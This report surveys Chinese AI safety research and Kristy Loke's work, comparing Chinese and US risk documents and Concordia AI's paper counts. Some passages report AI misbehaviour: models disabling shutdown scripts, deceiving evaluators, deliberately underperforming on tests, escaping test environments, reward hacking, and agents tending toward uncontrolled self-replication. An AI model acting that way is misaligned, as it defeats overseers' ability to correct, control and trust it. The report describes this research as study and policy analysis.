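# Kristy Loke on Chinese technical AI safety research and Chinese scientists' views of AI risk

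## Kristy Loke's work and what can be attributed to her

Kristy Loke researches how China develops and governs artificial intelligence (AI). She works largely from Chinese public sources, such as policy documents, draft laws, Communist Party journals and interviews with company founders. She has followed Chinese discussion of AI risk closely since about 2021. She writes in English, mostly for readers she thinks underestimate how much Chinese officials and companies worry about AI.

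Claims about AI safety in China tend to rest on one of three kinds of evidence: comparisons of statements about risk in Chinese and American documents, counts of technical AI safety papers from Chinese laboratories, or public statements by leading Chinese scientists. Loke is a named author of a comparison of documents and several analyses of expert and official opinion. The paper counts come from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that publishes regular reports on AI safety in China. Loke was once an affiliate there, so it is easy to credit her with its work by mistake.

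### Career

Loke trained in politics and economics, not computer science. According to her website, she has a bachelor's degree in philosophy, politics and economics from the University of Warwick and a master's in international and public affairs from the University of Hong Kong, and spent a semester at George Washington University. She then worked in Hong Kong as a corporate finance and risk analyst covering Chinese technology companies, mostly young ones according to DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. She has kept some of an analyst's habits. When asked which Chinese AI companies matter, she starts with what each firm's leaders are committed to and how they plan to make money.

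In 2023 she was a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where she studied how ChatGPT affected Chinese official thinking about innovation and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. She has also been an affiliate of The Future Society in Paris and of Concordia AI. More recently she became a research fellow at MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars program.

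### Published work

Her known output is small, and most of it is joint work.

- In late 2024 Loke recorded a long interview with Matt Cartwright and Jimmy Rhodes, two podcast hosts who live in Beijing. Preparing for AI's *CHINA'S AI REVOLUTION* ran it in two parts. Part 1 deals with companies, chips and industrial policy. Part 2, from January 2025, has her fullest remarks on safety.
- On 20 January 2025 the Oxford Martin School published a policy paper with eight authors, Loke second among them. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, asked which AI topics the two governments could usefully discuss.
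- In May 2025 the same eight people released a version for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared how documents from the two countries treat AI risk. Loke is third in the list of authors, as an independent researcher.
- In the second half of 2025 The Wire China, a news magazine, carried an article by Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk. The title states the thesis: *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.
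- In the summer of 2026 she contributed to a collection from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis on the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai that July. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, signed their four sections separately. Hers argues that openness, including the release of models for anyone to download, is a long-term Chinese strategy.

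A talk in Toronto is harder to place in the sequence. It covered how and why China sees AI development differently from Silicon Valley and what room that leaves for international coordination, topics similar to those in the Wire China article.

Two further projects were unfinished when she recorded the podcast. One, with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was about legal scholars' draft proposals for a Chinese AI law. The other was about the "new whole-of-nation system", a phrase Chinese leaders use for reorganising the state's role in innovation.

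Loke's website also says she has been featured in MIT Technology Review, IEEE Spectrum and DigiChina. That may only mean that journalists quoted her, so no article in any of the three should be listed as hers yet. The bigger gap for this report is that she has published no survey of Chinese technical safety research and no dedicated study of the views of Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, three of the scientists foreigners cite most often on AI risk in China.

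### What is hers and what is not

The dialogue papers have eight authors, so no finding in them can be credited to Loke alone. Her website describes the work as a report with Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University professor well known for his newsletter on Chinese AI, but leaves out the other six authors, including the lead author, Saad Siddiqui. Loke is best described as a co-author of the comparison. She and Ó hÉigeartaigh share equal credit for the argument in The Wire China.

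Citing the whole Asia Society collection as "Loke (2026)" would wrongly credit Loke with its on-the-ground reporting about safety. Its editors explain that Alvin Wang Graylin, Paul Triolo and Ran Guo travelled to Shanghai, while Loke added "a broader strategic lens". Some of the reporting is also hard to reconcile with what she has said elsewhere. In his section, Graylin reports that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and have little interest in the possibility of losing control of an AI system. Loke told Cartwright and Rhodes in 2024 that she thought the leading companies were "very risk aware".

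The transcript of part 1 of the podcast puts many of Cartwright's lines under Loke's name, including a long passage about delivery robots in Chinese hotels and a remark about disliking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The transcripts of both parts write the company name Zhipu as "Drupal". The written summary of part 1 wrongly associates Zhipu's GLM-4 model with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, although Loke correctly puts Lee at another company, 01.AI, in the interview. Quotations from the interview are usable only after checking from the context who is speaking.

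The first of the Concordia reports came out in October 2023, shortly before the international AI Safety Summit in Britain. The second, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), is a 107-slide deck dated 14 May 2024 that lists Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse as its authors. Ng and Tse also spoke for Concordia that month on a Carnegie Council podcast episode of the same name.

The technical chapter of the 2024 report is based on a database of papers and preprints that Concordia collected and sorted by research topic. The acknowledgements thank unnamed Concordia affiliates for helping to curate it. Loke was an affiliate at some point, though neither of her online profiles gives the dates, so she may have helped to find or sort papers. Even if she did, that wouldn't show that she chose the categories, decided what counts as a safety paper or drew the conclusions. Her affiliation is therefore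 not enough reason to name her as an author of either the 2024 report or the 2023 edition.

Loke's own words also suggest that the counts are not hers. When Cartwright and Rhodes asked about safety work in China, she said that interest in alignment had ballooned after ChatGPT, and for the papers themselves she referred them to "a document from Concordia AI". This is weak evidence, since people often talk about a former employer's work in the third person even when they contributed to it. Still, it is consistent with the author list, and the sensible default is to credit the counts to Zhou, Ng and Tse or to Concordia. Loke did make the looser judgement that Chinese researchers and firms had been closing a gap in awareness. She based it on following public statements, and said there were probably local debates she had no access to.

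### The vocabulary

Concordia's report is a good source for the basic terms because Zhou, Ng and Tse had to decide which papers to count. Their first term, frontier AI, covers the most capable general-purpose models and also narrower systems that are dangerous in their own field, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because it is narrow and harmless, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because it was too weak. GPT-3's successor, GPT-3.5, counted as frontier in the spring of 2024 but would not now, so the term is best read as relative to when it was used.

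Much of the concern about frontier AI centers on dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon, mounting cyberattacks or evading human control. Researchers approach the problem in several ways, and one hypothetical case is enough to show how these approaches differ. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that is good at chemistry.

- Alignment is the work of making the system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. An aligned chatbot helps a student with reaction rates and declines to help a poisoner.
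- Robustness is whether the system keeps working properly under unusual or hostile inputs. If the poisoner disguises the question as a piece of computer code and gets an answer, the chatbot is not robust.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Here, testers might measure how much the chatbot would help a novice make a nerve agent if it did answer.
- Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher might look for a pattern of activity inside the network that marks a request as dangerous, and check whether refusals depend on it.

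Concordia puts both evaluations and interpretability under "monitoring". It has another category, "systemic safety", for wider problems such as the misuse of AI in science and the detection of deepfakes. The scheme it uses to sort Chinese papers comes from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". English-speaking specialists distinguish the two. Zhou, Ng and Tse define safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and security as preventing attackers from compromising the systems themselves. Under these definitions, safety includes preventing a model from helping with a bioweapon, and security includes guarding its files against theft. Some topics belong to both, including the use of AI for cyberattacks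 and the resistance of models to hostile inputs. When a Chinese text doesn't make clear which is meant, Concordia translates the term as "AI safety/security".

*Anquan* also has a political sense. In his section of the WAIC collection, Triolo writes that in China the word has more often meant public safety and social stability than loss of control over AI, though he thinks this is starting to change. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him the working definition was security and control of information.

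This can mislead an English reader even when the translation is accurate. According to Concordia's report, several influential Chinese industry associations have set up projects or committees on AI safety and security, mainly dealing with content and data security. If a headline announced that a Chinese industry body had formed an "AI safety committee", most readers in London or San Francisco would picture people testing models for dangerous capabilities, but the committee might mainly work on keeping forbidden content out of chatbot answers.

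Readers could understand Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference differently depending on the translation. Loke gives part of the second of Xi's four points on AI as "ensuring safety, security, and controllability of AI". Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives the same passage as "ensure security and controllability". Webster, who edits DigiChina, points out in the same article that security and safety are generally one word in Mandarin, so the two versions don't disagree about what Xi said. But Webster's wording alone could suggest that Xi meant hackers and state secrets, while Loke's alone could suggest that he was endorsing AI safety in the Western sense.

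Assuming that *anquan* always means censorship would be just as wrong. Webster notes that the speech ended with a call for better measures against "loss of control". Following Sheehan, he adds that "control" here means more than keeping an AI system from going rogue, but certainly includes that. The items a Chinese text lists under *anquan* help show which meaning applies. If they include cyberattacks, pathogens or systems escaping human control, the text is about safety as Western researchers use the term, however the word was translated.

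The term "AGI" has a similar problem. Qian explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that when Beijing used 通用人工智能 in 2017, readers could safely take it to mean "general-purpose AI". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the term again, separately from general-purpose large models, and Qian argues that the milder reading is no longer safe. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote before that plan appeared, so their claim that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority applies to the documents of 2025. It needs to be checked against the newer wording before anyone repeats it in the present tense.

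## How Chinese and US documents on AI risk compare

To find topics for US–China talks, Siddiqui, Loke and their co-authors looked for risks, and ways of managing them, that official and company documents from both countries already described in similar terms. On technical safety, they found broad agreement that AI systems should be reliable and transparent, but only partial agreement on most other things, including what safety testers should look for. They collected the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June, and official thinking in both countries has changed a good deal since.

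### Choosing and coding the documents

The team took the government documents from the Digital Policy Alert database and Concordia's 2023 report on AI safety in China, then added white papers and model release papers from AI companies. Concordia's work is therefore a source of documents for a paper Loke co-authored, though the paper marks Siddiqui and Lujain Ibrahim as its core contributors.

The comparison covers 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, mostly from 2023 or later. It goes back as far as 2021 where material was scarce, particularly for Chinese companies, and includes a few older rules that still matter, such as China's regulations on recommendation algorithms. Because the aim was to see how each country describes its priorities to a domestic audience, it excludes city and state rules, international declarations, court decisions and think-tank reports, with an exception for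 two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars.

Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line in the original and labelled the relevant passages. Siddiqui and colleagues took labels from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive at Georgetown University, and added two categories of their own, one for dangerous capabilities and one for using AI to improve safety. AGORA's editors tag whole documents. Their entry for the Chinese *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, for example, lists 10 risk factors and 18 governance strategies. Siddiqui and colleagues labelled individual passages, each of which could carry several labels. An instruction for companies to test whether a model writes malware could be labelled as both a dangerous capability and an evaluation. The process produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

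They then graded the overlap for each risk and each governance approach. "Strong" meant most or all of the material agreed. "Moderate" meant some shared understanding but key differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

### Behind the "moderate" grades

Chinese and US documents overlap strongly on two of the eight risks, poor reliability and limited transparency to users. They overlap moderately on five and weakly on one, privacy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability as performing as required without failure, and China's industry ministry uses the word in much the same way. On transparency, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, requires AI providers to disclose certain information about their models. These are the least surprising results in the paper, since regulators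 of almost any product want it to work and want buyers to know what they are buying.

Robustness got a moderate grade more because the Chinese evidence was thin than because the documents disagreed. NIST defines the term. Alibaba and a 2021 industry white paper mention robustness as one of the problems of opaque models, but Siddiqui and colleagues couldn't tell whether they meant the same thing by it.

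American writers were more hopeful than Chinese writers about building governance on interpretability. Chinese writers mostly described opacity as a problem inherent in AI, and the company SenseTime listed an "interpretability risk". However, the Chinese industry ministry did connect interpretability to new governance mechanisms.

The US and Chinese documents cover different ranges of systems in their provisions on adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to write guidelines for this testing, focused on powerful general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses. A Chinese standard from the same year calls on service providers to test machine learning systems of all kinds, in scenarios ranging from an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs to one who controls the model's internals.

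Dangerous capabilities also got a single moderate grade, which covers some very different levels of agreement:

- **Weapons.** Overlap was "quite strong" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although American documents mention them more often. TC260 included AI-made chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 version of its generative AI standard and took them out of a later draft. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* has a similar history of the standard: an early draft listed deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, and the first draft of the more authoritative national version had no reference to long-term risks.
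- **Cyberattacks.** Biden's order covered autonomous cyber capabilities, and TC260 noted that AI could write malware. American officials also worried about accidentally helping rival countries to improve their cyber capabilities.
- **Persuasion.** OpenAI and other American laboratories treat it as a danger. The team found little recognition of it in China, though Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people.
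- **Self-replication and evading human control.** There was some Chinese concern, but Siddiqui and colleagues call this "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

### Two ways to test for hazardous chemicals

Governments and companies in China and the US want models tested with standard methods before and after release. The two countries differ on what the tests should measure, and the clearest case comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that tests AI models.

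CAICT released the first results from its safety benchmark in April 2024. It put hazardous chemicals, one of the benchmark's more than 20 items, under "content security", in a subcategory for violations of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order instead dealt with chemical risks in terms of how much AI adds to a person's ability to develop a weapon, compared with what the internet already offers, and what the same AI could add to defences.

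Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a toxic gas, and everything in its answer is already in ordinary textbooks. A tester looking for forbidden content marks this as a failure. A tester measuring added ability compares people who have the chatbot with people who have only a search engine, finds little difference, and records a low risk. Another chatbot might refuse any question that mentions a weapon but help someone fix a failing reaction, one innocent-looking step at a time. It would pass the content test but could do very badly on the test of added ability.

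A content test is far cheaper, since it doesn't require recruiting volunteers and watching them work. It can also detect a real problem, because a model shouldn't give out recipes for poisons even if search engines do. But a good score is weak evidence of whether the model would help a determined person. CAICT later renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines", which sounds closer to Western safety vocabulary, but Siddiqui and colleagues still read it as a test of what a model says.

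CAICT seems to have approached even AI takeover this way. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a CAICT report on its testing platform prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI taking over, and one benchmark apparently checks whether a model's outputs include "appeals for rights".

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The biggest weakness, in my reading of the numbers below, is who is being compared with whom.

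| Source of quotations | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 115 (48%) | 22 (12%) |
| Party and state executive bodies | 82 (34%) | 161 (85%) |
| Legislature | 0 | 2 (1%) |
| Others | 44 (18%) | 4 (2%) |
| Total | 241 | 189 |

Almost half of the Chinese quotations come from companies, while 85% of the American ones come from the executive branch, mostly from Biden's order. Some of the differences between "China" and "the US" may therefore be differences between companies and governments. On robustness, the paper compares a NIST definition with an Alibaba white paper and an industry report. Defining terms is a standards agency's job but often isn't the purpose of a company white paper. The American concern about persuasion, by contrast, came from OpenAI and other laboratories, and Biden's order didn't raise it.

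The grades also rest on judgement. Two authors graded each case of overlap independently, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They did not publish a formal measure of how often their grades matched before the discussion. This matters most for borderline cases. For example, dangerous capabilities received a single "moderate" grade, but a reader could reasonably grade the overlap as strong on weapons and weak on self-replication.

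The paper's account of the American position is also out of date, and is best read as the Biden administration's. President Trump rescinded Biden's order before the paper came out, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, but they expected some continuity in standards-setting, export controls and limited talks with Beijing. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 executive order started work on a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is still voluntary and incomplete.

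The comparison is evidence of what officials and companies thought worth writing down, not of what research was being done. A company can praise robustness in a white paper without employing anyone to work on it, and a university laboratory can publish on interpretability for years without any ministry noticing.

### Political content as a safety matter

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, objects that similar wording can serve quite different aims. Colville's main evidence is a set of generative AI standards that Chinese regulators issued in March 2025, effective that November. The standards require developers to guard against 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly.

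For example, one set of sample questions, which a key body in the drafting helped write, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock replies about the government's efforts to protect traditional culture and named no programmes. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones.

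When a Chinese company promises to test its models for *anquan*, which means both safety and security, it is partly promising political censorship. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a much-praised Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 had helped write these standards.

Siddiqui and colleagues had anticipated some of this, writing that Chinese evaluations focus more on politically sensitive content than on capabilities that matter for national security. They also warn that documents may not show how officials apply a rule, and that finding common ground is not the same as endorsing a policy. They advise limiting talks on technical standards to commercial product safety, including reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. Chinese and American engineers can agree on how to test whether a model fails on unusual inputs even if they disagree on political issues such as Taiwan.

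However, the caveats do not address a problem in the taxonomy, which is that none of the eight graded risks is political content. The method section mentions "AI-generated content risks" as an example of a category, but the paper reports no grade for it. The finding of at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy therefore leaves out the risk that Chinese regulators put first. If the team had graded that risk, it would almost certainly have found weak overlap.

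### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The finding about self-replication was soon out of date. In September 2024, five months after the team collected its documents, TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260 wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this was the regulator's first explicit loss-of-control scenario.

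The second version of TC260's framework, from September 2025, went further on weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe its warning that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is closer to the American focus on what a particular person could learn to do, though one proposed remedy, keeping sensitive material out of the training data, still controls content. For loss of control, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer stress that the framework is not binding and that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They also judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's.

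Other Chinese documents from that autumn were much less consistent. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies, published the same month, cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. In its newsletter, AI Safety in China, Concordia found that the guidelines briefly mention AI-assisted hacking but not other dangerous misuse or loss of control. In November the State Council, China's cabinet, called the risks from AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" in a white paper on arms control. The white paper therefore groups chemicals with weapons treaties rather than with gambling and pornography.

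CAICT's own report that November did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, an omission that AI Safety in China noted with some surprise. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also acknowledged that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones give more attention to frontier risks. Siddiqui and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year and a half earlier.

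On cyberattacks, however, CAICT had started to test something closer to how much a model adds to a person's abilities. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs needed no changes to cause real harm. To answer the American question fully, CAICT would also need to test how the same people did without a model, but its assessment was already very different from checking for banned topics.

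The standards work has since grown. TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group, which first met in March 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the group's priorities for the year include AI agents and safety guardrails, but none is specifically about weapons. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards by May. The same month, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does.

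TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, treats loss of control as partly a present risk. The defects it lists in existing models include taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also has a section on agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative, and warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that people may not be able to predict or control. In April 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues had found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about these risks, but a team repeating the exercise today would find much more.

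Version 3.0 is still guidance. In a state television interview on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, even though it isn't mandatory. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional tests of whether safety guardrails work.

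## The size and priorities of technical safety research in China

Chinese researchers published 57 papers on the safety of frontier AI in April 2026, by Concordia's count, up from about six a month in mid-2023. Papers are better evidence than policy documents of what researchers work on, but they leave out work that companies don't publish.

### How Concordia counts papers and groups

For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Each had to study a frontier model, so Concordia would leave out a study of why a small image classifier fails on blurred photographs, even if the same method later worked on a chatbot. Concordia accepted that this rule would exclude many relevant papers because it wanted a dataset it could be confident about.

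Concordia then sorted the papers into alignment, robustness, systemic safety and monitoring. Monitoring includes evaluations, interpretability, and work on trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model) and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The categories overlap. For example, Concordia puts research on making a model forget dangerous knowledge under alignment, but it would fit just as well with the work on misuse under systemic safety.

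To find the key research groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior people who guided the work. It calls them "anchor" authors. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more frontier safety papers. Papers were not added up across a group, so a department of ten professors with two papers each would not qualify.

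Eight of the 11 groups on the 2024 list had an anchor author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a top machine learning conference, or who ranked among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia expected good safety work from these groups because of those honours, though it called them incomplete and lagging indicators. Because the honours cover whole careers, they are much stronger evidence that accomplished people had taken up safety than that the safety papers themselves were good.

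### Growth since 2023

Output averaged about six papers a month for the first seven months of the dataset and nearly 15 a month for the next six, which implies roughly 130 papers in all. Over the same period, Concordia's list of key groups shrank from 13 to 11 because it had set a much higher bar of three frontier safety papers in the past year. Concordia removed five groups that had published too little and merged two Tsinghua University groups because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. It added four groups: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, a computer vision laboratory at Peking University, the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory.

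The newest figures are from Concordia's July 2026 edition. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. It now lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

The April figure is nearly four times the monthly average of early 2024. Conference deadlines can bunch papers together, but one busy month is unlikely to explain growth of this size. If Concordia loosened its definition of a safety paper between the two counts, that could explain some of the growth.

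Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. EconoTimes could find no figure for how much independent groups receive. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the data don't separate out AI safety. Foreign nonprofits can't easily fund these groups either, since they must register an office in China or, for temporary projects, send the money through a Chinese partner's bank account. These conditions favour established institutions, which fits the dominance of universities on Concordia's list.

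### What the papers are about

Alignment was the most popular direction in 2024. Earlier Chinese work had mostly refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. By 2024 the range was wider:

- Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University worked on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model corrects the output of a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising AI more capable than themselves.
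- A Fudan University group used a method modelled on evolution to fit AI agents to social norms.
- Researchers at Tianjin University asked whether developers can control a model's values across languages. A model that behaves well in English won't necessarily do so in Chinese.

Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered papers on "superalignment", the alignment of systems smarter than people. Later that year, researchers at Peking and Tsinghua published a method for making a model forget harmful knowledge. According to *AI Safety in China*, older methods tend to suppress the knowledge, so someone with a copy of the model may be able to train it back. The new method is meant to erase it permanently from the model's internal representations, and it did better than the alternatives in the team's tests. Permanent removal matters more in China than in most places because so many Chinese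 companies release their models for anyone to download.

Robustness is an older strength, and the first edition of Concordia's report, in 2023, already described Chinese work on it as internationally notable. Most of the studies test whether safeguards that work in ordinary conversation also work in other settings. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models stay safe when a request is written as computer code. A Tsinghua group and the company RealAI tested whether altered images could mislead the American models Google Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Peking University and WeChat AI researchers studied agents that shop online or use software tools, and found that a trojan in the underlying model could often make them misbehave.

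Some newer work is on defences. In 2025 a team at South China University of Technology trained models to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant, for example by explaining how to make coffee when asked how to build a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model to be harmful, it loses its general ability to follow instructions, so it is of little use to the attacker.

Evaluations changed the most. In 2023 Concordia found that Chinese safety tests for language models did not focus on dangerous capabilities. By the spring of 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* could cite Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench, which had more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Tianjin University's OpenEval tested for signs of "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Another Shanghai benchmark, FLAMES, tested for Chinese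 values such as harmony alongside the usual standards of harmlessness. Benchmarks built from questions, like CAICT's chemistry test, measure only a model's answers.

Shanghai AI Lab got closer to measuring behaviour in a 2025 study of whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission. The researchers gave agents a practical reason to replicate, either a surge in demand or a cut in their operating resources. They then tracked four stages: whether the agent recognised the need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a working copy and checked that the copy had solved the problem. More than half of the 21 models tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers designed the situations to encourage replication, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Still, the study is serious Chinese research on a risk that AI Safety in China was now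 covering as a technical topic. The year before, Siddiqui, Loke and their co-authors had found this risk far more often in American documents than in Chinese ones.

Interpretability was a much smaller share of the 2024 papers. In one of the few examples, researchers at Peking University found that they could read a model's representations of beliefs from its internal activity. They took this as a sign that language models have some "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe. Ma Yi's group at the University of Hong Kong instead tried to design networks that are mathematically interpretable from the start.

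The shortage is partly due to Concordia's rule, because much Chinese interpretability research studies models too small to count. The 2023 edition found extensive interpretability work at several laboratories, particularly in computer vision. The papers that AI Safety in China selected from the summer of 2025 include two on large language models. In one, researchers at Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba studied safety using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. In the other, a separate Zhejiang team studied what happens inside a model when someone gets past its safeguards. Concordia selected these papers because it found them interesting, so they can't show whether interpretability's share of the field has grown.

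### What companies do and publish

Paper counts are least informative about the companies that build China's leading models, though some of them do publish. Alibaba published a report on its alignment measures, adversarial testing and content screening, which Concordia AI covered in *AI Safety in China #20*. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a training task to score highly without doing what the developers wanted.

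Chinese companies publish safety results for few of their AI models. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and only nine models had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813, though the companies may have tested them privately. The companies released about 95 models each on average, so many were presumably minor versions that nobody would test separately, and the 3.6% figure probably understates how often companies publish results for their main models. The lack of results at launch is harder to excuse, because a company that tests a model before release could publish the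 result the same day.

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun run an AI safety community in China, and laboratory employees take their courses. From conversations with employees, they concluded that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities and are unwilling to accept delays. Their estimate is rough, and they were looking for donations and partners, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage. But it fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai about safety as a matter of compliance. Some of Graylin's contacts blamed US chip restrictions, arguing that laboratories short of computing power have less of it available for testing and are more likely to cut corners. These contacts also want the restrictions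 lifted, which gives them a reason to make this argument.

Loke says very little about technical safety research in part 1 of her interview with Cartwright and Rhodes. Cartwright, not Loke, tells the story about a Chinese chatbot that shuts down when asked about Beijing's Old Summer Palace.

The remarks that are clearly Loke's concern the pressures on companies. She singled out Zhipu for its steadfast commitment to AGI. She thought AGI by 2030 "might be possible", but warned that AI leaders have a lot to gain from presenting it as imminent. She found it hard to judge Chinese models by their benchmark scores, because companies struggling to survive and raise money are under pressure to game the tests. She said Western companies do the same, though perhaps to a lesser extent. Loke was talking about tests of ability, but a company could just as easily train a model to do well on a published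 safety benchmark.

Loke described the government as firm about political control and flexible about much else. She said officials dropped a clause requiring complete accuracy from the 2023 draft rules on generative AI because the industry could not have worked with it, but still expected public-facing products to stay within political red lines. She also mentioned pilot zones, where companies can experiment and contain any damage. Her account helps explain why a Chinese company would prioritize screening content, but it contains no evidence on how much any laboratory was testing for dangerous capabilities.

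### Comparing the field with Western research

In its 2023 edition, Concordia said that Chinese safety research differed in some respects from what was popular at leading American and British laboratories. By 2024 Chinese researchers were working on many topics that a Western researcher would have recognized, including the oversight of stronger models, unlearning and tests for power-seeking. The clearest remaining gap was in interpretability.

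Publication data on AI as a whole suggest that the two countries also organise research differently. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on an index of AI papers for the first quarter of 2026, which found that mainland Chinese research was the most concentrated on fashionable topics, while American research covered a wider range. Universities and public institutes still form the backbone of Chinese AI research, although leading companies and new laboratories have a concentrated influence. In the United States, company researchers are involved more widely. The index doesn't cover safety separately, but Concordia's list is also made up mostly of university groups. If Chinese safety researchers favour fashionable topics as much as other Chinese AI researchers do, a rising count of papers could also include much similar work on the same few problems.

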